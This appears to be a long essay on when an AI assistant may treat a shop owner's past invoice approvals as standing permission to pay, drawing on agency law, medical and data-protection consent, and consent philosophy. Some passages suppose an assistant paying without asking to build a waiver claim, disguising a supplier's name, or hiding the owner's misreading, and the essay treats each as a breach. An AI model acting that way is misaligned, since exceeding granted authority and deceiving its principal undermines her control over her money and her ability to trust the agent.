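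Ten earlier approvals do little to show that the eleventh was meant to cover later invoices too. Suppose there is a 30% chance that Rosa regards these payments as settled and a 70% chance that she wants to decide on each one. She might approve 98% of the invoices in the first case and 95% in the second, because she likes the supplier either way. With these invented figures, eleven approvals in a row raise the chance that she regards the payments as settled from 30% to only 38%. They are much better evidence that she is willing to pay.

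### When others have relied on the pattern

Even if Rosa never made a standing grant, it might be unfair of her to object to the twelfth payment. The law has two doctrines for such situations. Estoppel stops someone from denying an impression she created, once another person has relied on it. Waiver means giving up a requirement one could have enforced.

Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, estoppel makes a person liable for a deal that someone else made in her name if two conditions are met. First, a third party must have believed that the deal was on her account and justifiably changed position for the worse because of that belief. Second, she must have caused the belief, deliberately or carelessly, or have known about it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it.

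Earlier permissions can make someone appear to have continuing authority, as in a New Mexico judgment published by NMOneSource. A sand and gravel company authorised a man named Adams to order cement for a project, and the supplier delivered it in March and April 1968. In July, Adams ordered more without specific authority. The trial court found that the earlier dealings made him appear authorised, and that the company could not deny his authority to a supplier who had acted in good faith. Under the appeal decision, published by the Caselaw Access Project, the supplier must also act with reasonable prudence. When one of two innocent parties must bear a loss, it falls on the one whose conduct made the mistake possible.

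Rosa might likewise have to pay for goods that the assistant ordered without asking. Estoppel matters less when the assistant pays a bill she already owes, because the supplier has usually delivered the goods and is only collecting its money. The supplier must also know something that justifies its belief that the assistant has authority. In an older judgment published by the Arkansas Judiciary, the court said that outsiders may presume authority if they know that a principal has often authorised similar acts. But a supplier that knows Rosa approves each order separately has less reason to think the assistant can place one without her approval.

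This protection belongs to the supplier. Under section 8.09, an agent has a duty to act only within its actual authority, so Rosa could be liable to the supplier and still have a complaint against the assistant. To answer that complaint, the assistant would need to show that it had relied on her pattern of approvals. It might have paid a bill from its own account, expecting her to reimburse it as she had several times before. If it spent only Rosa's money, its claim of reliance would be weaker.

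Waiver is no easier to establish for the twelfth invoice. Under Section 1-303, a "course of performance" can help to show that a party has waived a term. The parties' agreement must involve repeated occasions for performance, and the other party must have knowingly accepted the conduct when they had a chance to object. The assistant asked Rosa about all eleven invoices, so she never had to decide whether to overlook a failure to ask. If the assistant paid the next six without asking, and Rosa saw each payment on her bank statement and said nothing, it would have a much better case for waiver on the eighteenth.

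An assistant that breaks the rule without objection can therefore have a better claim to a waiver than one that always asks. This advantage is limited because the principal must know about the conduct. In *Central Surety*, an insurance agent said he had been issuing temporary cover of a certain kind for ten years, but there was no good evidence that his principal knew. Butler held that a principal cannot acquiesce in conduct without knowing something about it. Until there is a waiver, the assistant would also breach its duty to Rosa with each payment it made without asking.

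Courts differ on when silence counts as permission. In *Ocean Acc. & Guarantee Corp., Ltd., v. Denner* (1952), branch employees spent many years endorsing and cashing cheques made out to their company. They had no authority to do so, but no one protested, and the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that the company could not deny their authority. English land law is stricter. In *London Tara Hotel Ltd v Kensington Close Hotel Ltd*, reported in Estates Gazette, a hotel kept using a neighbour's private road after its licence expired. The road's owner argued that it had impliedly permitted the use. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because permission requires an overt act that the owner intends others to understand as permission, and tolerating the use is not such an act.

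Rosa can end the supplier's protection by giving it notice. Under section 3.11, an agent's apparent authority ends when outsiders can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has actual authority. If Rosa told only the assistant to stop, its actual authority would end, but the supplier could still rely on what it had seen. If she writes to the supplier on Monday, she is still bound by last week's order, but the supplier can't rely on the old pattern for an order it receives after reading her letter.

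### What it means that the assistant always asked

If Rosa neither made a grant nor lost her right to object, the record is only evidence of what she wants. The assistant asked before every payment and Rosa answered every time, which supports this conclusion because it suggests that she had kept the decision for herself.

Judges have drawn a similar inference in disputes over land. In 1899, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court said that asking an owner for permission to cross is "in the nature of an admission" that one has no right of way. In *Howard v. O'Neill*, an earlier Massachusetts case, Judge Dewey called evidence that someone had asked one or more times "very pertinent". An assistant that asked eleven times will likewise find it hard to say that it reasonably believed it had standing permission all along.

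Rosa's failure to stop the questions may also count against a grant. Suppose each time the assistant asked, an owner who regarded the payments as settled would have a 10% chance of telling it to just pay them without asking. An owner who wanted to decide each time would never say this. After eleven requests without such a remark, the chance that Rosa regards the payments as settled falls from 38% to 16%. On these assumptions, a long run of separate approvals is evidence against a standing grant.

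That argument depends on why the assistant asked. A bookkeeper may ask out of habit, having come from a firm where the owner signed off every bill. Payment software may offer only "approve" and "reject", so the user can't give an answer that covers future bills. Or the assistant may ask because Rosa happens to be in the room. In these cases, the questions are weak evidence of her wishes. If answering takes her only a second, she may hardly notice them. If the chance that she would tell the assistant to stop asking is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate is 35%, close to what it was before taking her silence into account.

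Showing that the questions were only a habit removes an objection to a standing grant but does not establish one. Quimbee's *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* describes a Kentucky church that often hired a painter and routinely let him take on his brother as a helper. In 1986, the church hired him again, and nobody mentioned a helper. Casebriefs' *Mill Street Church of Christ v. Hogan* treats past practice as a major factor in whether he had implied authority to hire a helper. But the church had given him a new job, and past practice helped to show what that job included. Rosa would do something similar if she handed the assistant a pile of bills and said "deal with these". The habit of paying this supplier would then be a good reason to think she meant its invoice too.

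A run of single approvals does not by itself give the assistant permission to pay the twelfth invoice when it arrives in the post. She has done nothing new that her past approvals could help explain.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose that after approving the eleventh invoice, Rosa says, "You needn't keep asking." Like a click on "always allow", her remark grants the standing permission that the approvals alone did not. The eleven approvals now help show what that permission covers, presumably ordinary invoices from this supplier for less than 400 pounds. As in *Koricic*, it would probably not cover an optional contract, enclosed with the next invoice, committing her to a year of minimum orders.

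The remark also would not excuse an undisclosed conflict of interest. If the supplier secretly pays the assistant a commission, section 8.06 of the Restatement requires the assistant to disclose all the material facts before Rosa can consent to the arrangement. Her consent must also concern a specific act or a specified type of act.

Rosa might say instead, "I always say yes to these, don't I?" That could be a permission, a complaint or just an observation. The assistant can settle this by asking whether she wants it to pay such invoices without checking from now on. She has to answer only one more question, and it gives her a choice that none of the eleven earlier questions did.

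Suppose Rosa refused one of the eleven invoices and approved the other ten. The chance that she regards the payments as settled then falls to 19%, using the same figures as for the unbroken run and before counting her silence about the questions. Estates Gazette's report of *Beresford*, a 2003 House of Lords case, contains a similar argument that a landowner who occasionally shuts people out for a day makes it plain that they enter on other days because he chooses to let them. The Supreme Court overruled *Beresford* in *Barkas v North Yorkshire County Council* (2014), so the argument has to be judged on its merits. It seems sound in Rosa's case if she refused because she had looked at the bill and decided against it.

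But if she said, "Not this one, the delivery was short, but the rest are fine," she may have given standing permission with an exception for short deliveries. If she had already made a standing grant, refusing one invoice would not normally revoke it, just as cancelling one piano lesson does not dismiss the teacher.

The assistant's contract may also say that Rosa must approve each payment. Under section 1-303, express terms prevail over a course of dealing when the two cannot reasonably be reconciled. Here they agree, because the assistant got Rosa's approval all eleven times. Even a record of payments made without asking might not be enough to establish a standing grant. In *Central Surety*, the written authority said that the agent had no powers beyond those it listed. The agent recalled a manager telling him, "you are your own boss down there", but Butler found the evidence too vague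 to support the wider power he claimed.

A written rule may protect Rosa less against outsiders if she has repeatedly ignored it. Church Law and Tax's *Contracts* (2000) reports a New York ruling that a church could be liable for a building contract its pastor had signed without the board's authorisation, because the church had ratified similar deals before. Rosa has never ratified an unauthorised payment. She approved all eleven in advance, as the contract required, so the assistant must bring her the twelfth invoice too.

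## Stale approvals and the rule agency law applies to them

Suppose Rosa did say, after the eleventh invoice, that the assistant needn't keep asking about this supplier's ordinary bills under 400 pounds. The twelfth arrives seven months later, and she hasn't mentioned the supplier since giving that standing grant.

An approval can go stale because time passes without the assistant learning anything new, or because something relevant changes, such as the supplier's prices. A change of facts can matter on both readings, since it may weaken the evidence that Rosa is willing or put the next payment outside the scope of what she permitted. Time alone distinguishes the two readings better, because the passing of months weakens evidence of present consent but doesn't affect a standing grant that had no time limit.

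### Seven months of silence

If past approvals are evidence of present consent, the chance that Rosa is still willing is about 80% under the earlier model, roughly enough for a refundable bill but too low for a payment she could never recover. If they are a standing grant, the assistant may make either payment, unless she and the assistant understood at the time that she meant only the next few months. How quickly shop owners tend to change their minds would then matter only if it helped show what the two had understood.

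Silence can be informative. Suppose the supplier billed Rosa every month, the assistant paid, and she saw each payment on her bank statement. If she had turned against the supplier, she would probably have said so. Assuming a 70% chance that she would have, her silence raises the assistant's estimate that she still approves from 80% to about 93%. If the supplier sent no bills during those months, she had no occasion to complain, and the estimate stays at 80%, or falls because she may have stopped ordering. The two silences therefore count differently on the evidence reading but not on the grant reading, because Rosa has revoked nothing in either case.

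### When the facts change

Now suppose the supplier has doubled its prices and Rosa hasn't heard. Goods that cost 150 pounds now cost 300, which is still below her limit. On the evidence reading, the assistant should be less confident that Rosa would approve, and how much less depends on why prices rose. If a bad harvest has doubled every supplier's prices, she has nowhere cheaper to go and would probably still pay. If only this supplier has raised its prices, she may well want to switch. On a strict grant reading, the bill is within the limit she set, so the assistant may pay it unless "ordinary bills" implied ordinary prices.

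If the supplier's owner has sold the business, the assistant first has to work out whom Rosa's permission covers. If the buyer acquired the company's shares, the same company still sends the bills, but if the buyer took over only the customers and the stock, the next invoice may come from a company Rosa has never dealt with. Someone who follows the evidence reading would care more about whether she valued the goods or the old owner.

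The price rise exposes a gap in the evidence reading. Rosa doesn't know about it, so she is as willing to pay today as she was yesterday, but her answer would change if the assistant told her. The evidence reading gives the sensible result only if it concerns her informed willingness, which is what she would say about this payment if she knew what the assistant knows.

### Section 3.09 of the Restatement

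Section 3.09 of the American Law Institute's Restatement covers these situations and gives two ways for actual authority to end. It ends as the agent and the principal have agreed, for example on a set date. It also ends when new circumstances mean the agent should reasonably conclude that "the principal no longer would assent" to the agent acting for her. A separate section covers express revocation, which takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

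The second part can apply even if Rosa has not changed her mind. According to US Legal's *Duration and Termination of Agency*, a change in business conditions may end or suspend an agent's authority if the agent should infer that the principal would refuse consent if she knew of the change. An assistant that has seen two rivals offering the same goods at half the price may therefore lose its authority to pay without asking. It probably keeps that authority if prices have doubled everywhere.

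In *Kip v. Howes* (1869), an early New York judgment, Jones reached a similar result by different reasoning. The principals had authorised their agent, Anderson, to repay a 30,000-dollar loan and collect the securities they had pledged for it. When Anderson brought the money, the lenders refused it, saying the principals also owed them for a separate stock transaction. Anderson had no power to settle that claim, so his authority had become useless. Jones presumed, from general experience of how people behave, that principals do not continue a useless authority.

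But Jones added that outsiders who know of such a change may assume the authority continues until the news has had a reasonable time to reach the principal. Before then, "there can be no presumption of a withdrawal". Everyone in the case worked in lower Manhattan, so that time ended by the following day at the latest.

Jones was therefore presuming that the principals had actually withdrawn the authority, which they could do only after hearing the news. Under the newer rule, as US Legal summarises it, the agent has to work out what the principal would say if she heard the news. Suppose Rosa is on a long flight when the supplier doubles its prices. If Jones's reasoning about outsiders also applied to the assistant, Rosa's permission would stand at least until she landed. Under the newer rule, it may end as soon as the assistant opens the price list. The newer rule suits an agent that often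 learns things before its principal does.

### Whether time alone ends authority

Section 3.09 does not mention the passage of time. A long silence could end an agent's authority under the second part only if the silence itself gave reason to conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Some older cases address time more directly.

The case closest to Rosa's gap is *Beaucar v. Bristol Federal Savings & Loan Ass'n*, in which Kosicki (1969) ruled in Connecticut on a power of attorney that nobody had used for nine months. Hubert Pons, who was 84 and in hospital with pneumonia, signed it on 31 January 1966 to let his niece act for him. On 3 November, she took a copy to two banks and asked to withdraw 7,101.49 dollars from one and 5,508.07 from the other. Neither bank paid, and Pons died fifteen days later. His executor, who was the niece's brother, sued both banks.

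The executor lost mainly because Pons had been too confused to appoint anyone. But the court also upheld a second ground, that even a valid power would have ended by November. Kosicki held that if a power of attorney specifies no time, the authority ends after a reasonable period. That period depends on the nature of the act, the formality of the authorisation, "the likelihood of changes in the purposes of the principal", and other factors. The executor's claim that the authority lasted indefinitely appeared "untenable".

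Those factors point in different directions in Rosa's case. Small, regular bills favour a long period, while a passing remark favours a shorter one because it is much less formal than a signed document. The likelihood that her purposes will change is close to the rate in the earlier model. If she changes suppliers every spring, a permission given in January counts for little by June.

*Beaucar* gives limited support to the idea that time alone is enough. The court had already decided the case on other grounds, and Pons's illness gave the banks more reason for doubt than the passage of time did. The power had also never been used before. Kosicki distinguished a New York case in which a bank had honoured a more specific power of attorney on various occasions, so regular use may help to keep an authority in force.

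The outcome also depends on the facts of each case. The Supreme Court of Connecticut (1953) held that a company's agreement to pay sales commissions lasted for a reasonable time or until the company revoked it, expressly or by implication. The trial judge had to decide whether too much time had passed, and was entitled to find that the agreement was still in force.

These cases don't fit a pure grant reading, because authority can run out without anyone revoking it or agreeing on an end date. They don't match the evidence reading's gradual decline either, because under a reasonable-time rule the assistant has full authority until the period ends and none afterwards. A defender of the grant reading can say that judges are only supplying the time limit the parties would have set if they had thought about it. This is plausible for *Beaucar*, since people can judge from the start how formal an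 authorisation is and how often the principal's plans are likely to change.

### Reading an old instruction by present wishes

Deborah DeMott, the legal scholar who was the Restatement's reporter, holds in *Defining agency and its scope* (2015) that when an agent decides how to act, it must interpret its instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at that time. Suppose Rosa told the assistant in March to pay bills promptly, and by October the shop is short of cash. The assistant should realise that she would now want to use the full thirty days the supplier allows, even though she hasn't changed her instruction.

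But DeMott also describes a principal's consent to transactions as an advance expression of her will. That consent "continues to lurk" and can bind her to a later transaction within its scope that she would by then rather avoid. If Rosa authorised the assistant to order from the supplier and has since privately changed her mind, an October order can still bind her.

The two accounts are compatible because lurking consent explains why the October order commits Rosa, while the duty of interpretation governs what the assistant owes her when it decides whether to place the order. If the assistant knows that she has changed her plans, it can't rely on the literal words of an old instruction, but if it has no way of knowing, she has to accept the result.

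Lurking consent is less harsh because Rosa can interrupt it. DeMott points out in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that a principal can always give an agent new instructions or end the agent's authority, even when doing so breaks a contract. That ongoing control is a good reason to let consent last, but a weaker one when Rosa has forgotten that the permission exists.

DeMott also distinguishes an agent from someone who must act in another person's best interests. An agent acts as an extension of the principal, so under section 3.09 the assistant has to consider whether Rosa would agree to the payment. It can't rely on outdated authority on the grounds that the payment would be good for her.

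### Whether this is the evidence reading under another name

Under agency law, treating an approval as a standing grant arguably requires the same inquiry as treating it only as evidence of present consent. Section 2.01 of the Restatement defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes about the principal's wishes "at the time of taking action". Under section 3.09, a well-founded prediction that the principal would refuse ends the authority, even if the principal has done nothing to revoke it. An assistant unsure about an old permission from Rosa must therefore consider every clue to what she would say today, including a price list, a remark to a customer or an email to a rival firm.

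The two rules differ mainly when the clues are inconclusive. Under section 3.09, authority continues until the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer assent. On the evidence reading, the assistant needs enough confidence that the principal *would* assent. The table compares them, using the earlier thresholds of 80% for a mistake five times as bad as asking a question and 99% for one a hundred times as bad. For illustration, it assumes that an agent should conclude that Rosa would refuse once refusal is more likely than not.

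| Chance that Rosa would still assent | Evidence reading, mild mistake | Evidence reading, serious mistake | Section 3.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Pay | Ask | Authority stands |
| 60% | Ask | Ask | Authority stands |
| 20% | Ask | Ask | Authority has ended |

At 60%, the assistant still has authority, but its duty to follow Rosa's present wishes may be a reason to ask her anyway. If it pays without asking and she objects, she can complain that it served her poorly, but not that it lacked permission.

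The two can also differ in the opposite direction. If an unwanted payment is only one and a half times as bad as a question, the rule from the evidence reading lets the assistant pay whenever the chance of assent is above a third. At 40%, it would pay, even though under section 3.09 it no longer has authority.

In court, this difference is about the burden of proof. As Kosicki explained, anyone who claims that an agency existed or has ended must prove it. If Rosa clearly gave the permission and nobody can show what she wanted in October, the permission stands. But US Legal quotes a Kansas court's rule that an agency is presumed to continue "unless such a length of time has elapsed as destroys the presumption". The burden of proof might still protect the assistant after seven months, but probably not after seven years.

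The difference between the two is clearer when the agent doesn't know the relevant facts. Under section 3.07, a principal's death ends an agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. A dead principal can't be willing, so the authority that lasts until then cannot depend on present willingness. Similarly, if Rosa secretly changes her mind, the assistant has no reason to conclude that she would refuse, so its authority survives under section 3.09.

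Authority that has ended may not come back when the evidence improves. Suppose the supplier doubles its prices in April, which ends the assistant's authority, and restores the old prices in June. On the evidence reading, the assistant's estimate of Rosa's consent rises again and it may resume paying. In *Kip v. Howes*, Jones held that a principal can renew an authority that circumstances have ended, but looked for something the principals had done to renew it. When a lender complained that the loan was still unsettled, one principal answered that he would "see to it", which Jones thought suggested that he would deal with it himself. However, US Legal's summary allows for changes that only suspend an authority, so Rosa might not need to grant it again after a brief price rise.

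Section 3.09 is best understood as a mixed rule, in which the principal's own act creates the authority and sufficiently strong evidence about her wishes can end it. A defender of the grant reading might argue that the section fits that reading entirely, because every permission contains unspoken conditions and the section merely enforces them. This works for the price rise, because Rosa probably took ordinary prices for granted. It is less convincing if the supplier sells coffee and she has since decided to turn her café into a bookshop. She may not have had any such condition in mind when she gave the permission, yet an assistant that has seen her plans should conclude that she would no longer assent.

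### What the supplier may still rely on

Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority can continue after actual authority has lapsed, just as it can continue after Rosa withdraws authority but tells only the assistant. Suppose she has let the assistant order stock for years, and it then sees her plans for the bookshop. It should stop ordering coffee, but if it still orders some from a supplier that doesn't know about those plans, the order may bind her.

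The supplier's position is weaker if it knows what has changed. In *Kip v. Howes*, the lenders had created the obstacle themselves by demanding more money, so they could not rely on Anderson's old authority when they later settled with him. Likewise, a supplier that has just doubled its prices and knows that Rosa has not heard about the increase would have some reason to wonder whether the assistant may still order on the old terms.

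According to US Legal, a principal who ends an agency must make sure that former customers actually learn of it, while a published notice is enough for other people. The notice need not be formal, and an outsider has notice if they know the principal has appointed a different agent for the same job. In *Beaucar*, the executor also argued that the niece had apparent authority, but he offered no evidence of earlier dealings with the banks, and an unused permission gives outsiders nothing to rely on, however recent it is.

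### How medicine and data protection set a duration

Doctors face the no-news test whenever a patient consents to an operation weeks beforehand. According to the Department of Health's *Reference guide to consent*, published for England in 2009, valid consent generally lasts indefinitely unless the patient withdraws it. The doctor or a colleague should tell the patient about any new evidence of risks or new treatment options and reconfirm the consent. If the patient's condition has changed significantly, the doctor may need to seek consent again. After a significant time, it is good practice to check that the patient still wants the operation, even if there is nothing new to tell them.

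This advice separates whether consent is still valid from whether to check it, two questions that agency law tends to treat as one. Time alone does not invalidate the consent, as the grant reading holds, but it gives the doctor a reason to check, as the evidence reading would recommend. Rosa's assistant could likewise treat her seven-month-old permission as valid and still mention the invoice to her.

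Newer guidance puts more weight on checking. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, advises them in *Decision making and consent*, in effect since November 2020, to review a patient's decision immediately before treatment. The review is particularly important if significant time has passed, if the patient's condition or any part of the treatment has changed, if the doctor has reason to believe the patient has had second thoughts, or if a colleague had the original conversation. The last condition would apply to a new assistant who takes over the log and finds a permission that Rosa gave to someone else.

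The GMC does not give consent an expiry date either. It requires doctors to tell patients that they can change their minds at any time, and it recommends regular reviews during ongoing treatment. Frequent checks make sense in medicine because an unwanted operation is a grave harm and the patient is usually there to answer. An unwanted 300-pound payment would do less harm, and Rosa is away when the invoice arrives.

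The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also sets no fixed time limit for consent. How long a person's consent to the use of their data lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent, and what the person expects. If a company's use of the data changes considerably, the old consent is no longer valid and the company needs new consent. European guidance recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals, partly to remind people how the company uses their data and how they can object.

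Consent here ends when the company changes what it does with the data. If it collected addresses for deliveries and now wants to use them for advertising, it needs fresh consent, even if its customers would be happy with the idea. This resembles the question of scope when Rosa's supplier changes hands. For as long as it uses the data, the company must also be able to prove that the person consented. That burden seems fair, because a company usually relies on consent for its own purposes, whereas an agent is supposed to act for the person who gave the permission.

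| | When time passes without news | When relevant facts change |
|---|---|---|
| American agency law | Authority lasts for a reasonable time if the parties set no date | Authority ends if the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer assent |
| Medical consent in England | Consent remains valid, but the doctor should check before treatment | The doctor should tell the patient and reconfirm the consent |
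| EU data protection | No fixed limit, but companies should refresh consent at intervals | Consent is no longer valid if the use of the data changes considerably |

None of the three fields has a single expiry period for approvals. In all three, changed facts matter more than the passage of time alone. When time has passed, the usual practice in medicine and data protection is to ask the person again.

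### Expiry dates or lapse on changed facts

Rosa can avoid much of this uncertainty by setting an expiry date. Under the first part of section 3.09, if she and the assistant agree that a permission will last until 31 December, it ends that day, and no one has to judge what she would now want. The date also protects her from permissions she has forgotten giving and from changes the assistant fails to notice.

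The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how long such a permission should last. Suppose an invoice arrives every month, an unwanted payment is five times as bad as a question, and Rosa is willing each time she renews the permission. The table shows how many unwanted payments the assistant would make, on average, before each renewal. The last column adds the harm from those payments to the burden of the renewal question and divides the total by the number of months the permission lasts. On the same scale, the burden of asking about every invoice would be 1 a month.

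| Permission expires after | Unwanted payments before renewal | Average cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 4 months | 0.3 | 0.68 |
| 6 months | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 12 months | 2.1 | 0.98 |
| 24 months | 6.1 | 1.32 |

With these invented figures, a standing permission should expire after about four months, and a two-year permission is worse than none. Four months is shorter than the seven months for which the assistant could rely on an approval when deciding about a single payment, because a renewal question also improves the assistant's information about all later payments. If an unwanted payment were twenty times as bad as a question, asking about every invoice would be at least as good as a standing permission with any expiry date.

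An expiry date is a crude limit, however. Rosa has to renew a permission for a supplier she has used happily for twenty years, while the assistant can still pay a supplier that doubled its prices the day after she renewed. If renewals are frequent, Rosa may also start approving them automatically, as some of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey did with permission requests. A renewal she approves without reading extends the permission but adds little evidence of what she wants.

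Letting an approval lapse when the facts change avoids needless renewals, but the assistant has to notice the change and judge its importance. Rosa and the supplier may not know whether her permission is still in force. In *Beaucar*, the banks had to decide at the counter whether a nine-month-old document was still valid, and the court answered that question three years later. An assistant that earns a fee on each payment would also have a motive to overlook a change that ended its authority.

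Expiry dates can also create uncertainty if people ignore them. According to US Legal, when a principal and agent carry on after the agreed end of a contract, courts presume that they have renewed it for a similar period, unless there is evidence to the contrary. If Rosa's one-year arrangement with the assistant ends in December and both continue as before, a court may presume that they have agreed to another year. For the date to protect Rosa, the assistant should stop paying when it arrives and ask her whether to continue.

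The two methods work well together, because a date limits the damage from changes that nobody notices, and section 3.09 covers those the assistant notices before then. Rosa can also include the changes she foresees in the terms of the permission. She might tell the assistant to pay this supplier until the end of April, but to check with her first if prices rise by more than 10%, the bank details change or someone else takes over the business. The assistant would then have to predict her wishes only about changes she had not mentioned.

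## Approvals given by mistake or in a passing mood

A stale approval was sound when Rosa gave it, but an approval can also be faulty from the start, because she misunderstood what she was approving or her mood that evening swayed her. People also refuse things by mistake or in bad moods, and a faulty refusal may deserve different treatment from a faulty approval.

### A misread name as evidence

Suppose the eleven invoices came from Barlow Foods, which began supplying the shop last year. Each time, Rosa read the name as Marlow Foods, a firm she has dealt with for years. When the twelfth invoice arrives, she says she is glad she stayed with Marlow, and the assistant realises she has been misreading the name.

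On the evidence reading, her remark is an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the approvals are good evidence of what she thinks of Marlow but almost no evidence of what she thinks of Barlow. If the assistant initially estimated a 60% chance that she would be willing to pay Barlow, it should return to that estimate.

The assistant should have allowed for such a mistake before she spoke. Suppose there was a 5% chance that she was misreading the name every time. She would then approve 98% of the invoices whatever she thought of Barlow. With the earlier figures for a careful reader, eleven approvals raise the estimated chance that she is willing to pay Barlow from 60% to about 97%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the first three approvals, and a hundred more would add nothing, because a repeated misreading would produce them just as reliably. More approvals could therefore never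 bring the estimate to the 99% the assistant needs to pay without asking when an unwanted payment is a hundred times as bad as a question.

People who supervise AI agents may often approve actions carelessly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier prompts. This is a company study that supports Anthropic's own product.

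### Whether the mistake undoes the permission

The grant reading allows three answers. Rosa's approvals may never have permitted any payment to Barlow. They may have permitted the payments until someone corrected the error. Or they may have permitted the payments but left the assistant with a duty to speak up if it noticed the error.

Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, defends a view that leads to the first answer. He writes mainly about people who lie to get someone into bed, but part of his case rests on a general account of consent that he calls the Intentions Thesis, which holds that the rights we waive are the rights we intend to waive. He argues that rights give a person control over areas of her life, and that she controls them fully only if her intentions determine what others may do there. These intentions have unspoken limits. Someone who agrees that a friend may bring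 her dog round has not agreed to a rabid dog, even if he never thought about rabies.

On this account, a mistake invalidates consent when it hides a deal breaker, a feature that would have led the person to refuse if she had known about it. Rosa's misreading makes no difference if she would have paid Barlow just as happily as Marlow, but if she would have refused, she never permitted the payments.

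Dougherty tests the account on a case where nobody is at fault. Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney agrees. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin, and Courtney would have refused if she had known. Dougherty accepts that Courtney did not validly consent, but he thinks Candace has a full excuse. Candace would clearly lack valid consent if she knew about Stalin and knew that Courtney would object. Dougherty argues that her ignorance cannot make the consent valid, because whether Courtney consents depends on facts about Courtney.

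Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, reject that last step. They distinguish what the person giving consent must understand from what the person asking for it must disclose, and they attribute the harm of deception to a failure of disclosure. In one example, Yadira asks Dashawn for fifty dollars for child refugees but plans to keep the money. She knows he would refuse if he knew this, so by lying she takes control of his decision, much as she would by threatening him. Candace can't control Courtney's decision in this way, because she knows no more about the skis than Courtney does. Bromwich and Millum therefore consider Courtney's consent valid, and they hold that what the other person knows matters because it determines who controlled the choice.

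They also argue that Dougherty's account would make consent exhausting to obtain. People who have good reason to suspect that consent is invalid must check, as a doctor must if a patient seems confused after a head injury. If any unknown deal breaker can undo consent, people nearly always have reason to suspect it. Rosa's assistant might have to check a supplier's ownership, politics and treatment of its drivers before each payment. Dougherty can reply that a person with an unusual requirement may have to mention it, as Rosa should if she won't buy from firms whose owners hunt.

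Bromwich and Millum credit a referee with the further objection that one more fact can cancel a deal breaker. Suppose Rosa would have refused the invoices if she had known that they came from Barlow, but would have approved them if she had also known that Barlow charges a third less for the same goods. On Dougherty's account, the first fact undoes her consent, even though she approved the invoices knowing neither fact and would have approved them knowing both. It is hard to see why the answer she would have given knowing only the first fact should decide the matter.

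*Not What I Agreed To* (Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa 2021) argues that in some cases of deception the victim gives valid consent, but to something other than what happened. It uses semantic conventions, the shared rules that fix what people's words mean, to distinguish these cases from ones where a lie leaves the consent intact. If Rosa said "pay Marlow", her permission was valid but did not cover Barlow. If she tapped "approve" under an invoice headed "Barlow Foods", she more plausibly permitted payment of that invoice, whatever name she had in mind.

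In business, the form of Rosa's approval is worth considering. The legal scholar Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, treats consent in American injury law as a person's actual willingness, which need not be communicated, though a fundamental mistake may arguably undo it. But he thinks a communicative view may suit contracts, because people benefit when courts enforce agreements on their public terms. An instruction to pay a named firm is closer to a contract than to a kiss or a medical examination, so there is a good case for holding Rosa to the name on the invoice she approved.

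### What the assistant caused, knew or could not have known

Suppose the assistant had filed Barlow's bills under "Marlow" to avoid awkward questions. Dougherty gives a similar example, in which his friend Aisha wants to bring her Chihuahua into his flat. She knows he loathes Chihuahuas, so she tells him it is a Great Dane, and he hands over his key. He agreed to let in a dog, but not the Chihuahua. The same is true if she is unsure whether he minds Chihuahuas and lies just in case. Bromwich and Millum would agree, because she used the lie to control his answer.

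Manson takes a more lenient view, which Bromwich and Millum describe and criticise. He thinks deception invalidates consent only if it hides a strong deal breaker, meaning a fact that would have led the person to refuse even if her circumstances or preferences had been somewhat different. On his view, consent remains valid if the lie concerned something that only narrowly affected her decision. Bromwich and Millum reply that it doesn't help a deceived person to hear that she would not have minded if her life had gone slightly differently, because the liar still controlled the decision she actually made. By this reasoning, an assistant that disguised the name controlled Rosa's decision even if she only slightly prefers Marlow.

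Bromwich and Millum's account has more trouble with an honest mistake. Suppose the assistant mistyped the label, and Rosa saw only "Marlow" on her screen. Nobody lied to her, so on their account her consent seems to stand, even though she could not have caught the error. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa's approach gives the more natural result that she permitted a payment to Marlow and the assistant sent the money elsewhere.

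The assistant may instead have shown Rosa the right name, noticed that she misread it, and kept quiet. As an example of how silence can deceive, Bromwich and Millum describe a doctor who lists a drug's side effects but leaves out a serious one, implying that there are no others. An assistant that hears Rosa praise Marlow and then asks, "So shall I pay it?" likewise encourages a belief it knows to be false. It also works for her, so it has less excuse for staying silent than a stranger would.

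In the original version, the assistant had no reason to suspect anything until her remark. Simons describes a doctrine of "apparent consent", under which most American courts do not hold someone liable for an act if he reasonably but wrongly believed that the other person consented. The 1891 vaccination case is perhaps the most famous example. Simons is writing mainly about injuries to people, but the same reasoning applies to an assistant that did as it was told. Dougherty also allows that the law might protect people who rely on a mistaken agreement about property. Candace might be entitled to leave the skis where they are until the agreed term ends or she can find somewhere else. He would not extend this protection to consent about bodies, where a person must stop as soon as she discovers that the other does not consent.

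| | The eleven payments already made | The twelfth payment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant disguised the name | Rosa did not permit them, and the assistant owes her for any loss | The assistant needs a new approval |
| The assistant noticed the misreading and said nothing | Rosa probably did not permit those made after it noticed | The assistant needs a new approval |
| The assistant could not have known | Rosa permitted them, or the assistant has an excuse | The assistant should tell her before paying |

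The theories disagree mostly about the middle column, and even there the practical difference can be small, because Rosa probably owed Barlow the money anyway if it delivered the goods. They hardly disagree about the twelfth payment, because the assistant knows about the mistake once Rosa has made her remark. If it then pays without telling her, it is no longer relying in good faith on a misleading approval. The second answer, that the permission stands until someone corrects the error, therefore protects the assistant only until it learns of the error, when it has a duty to tell her.

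### A mistaken refusal

Mistakes affect refusals differently from approvals. In Dougherty's example of the stolen gnome, Bethany's refusal to let him cross her lawn counted even though she based it on a false belief.

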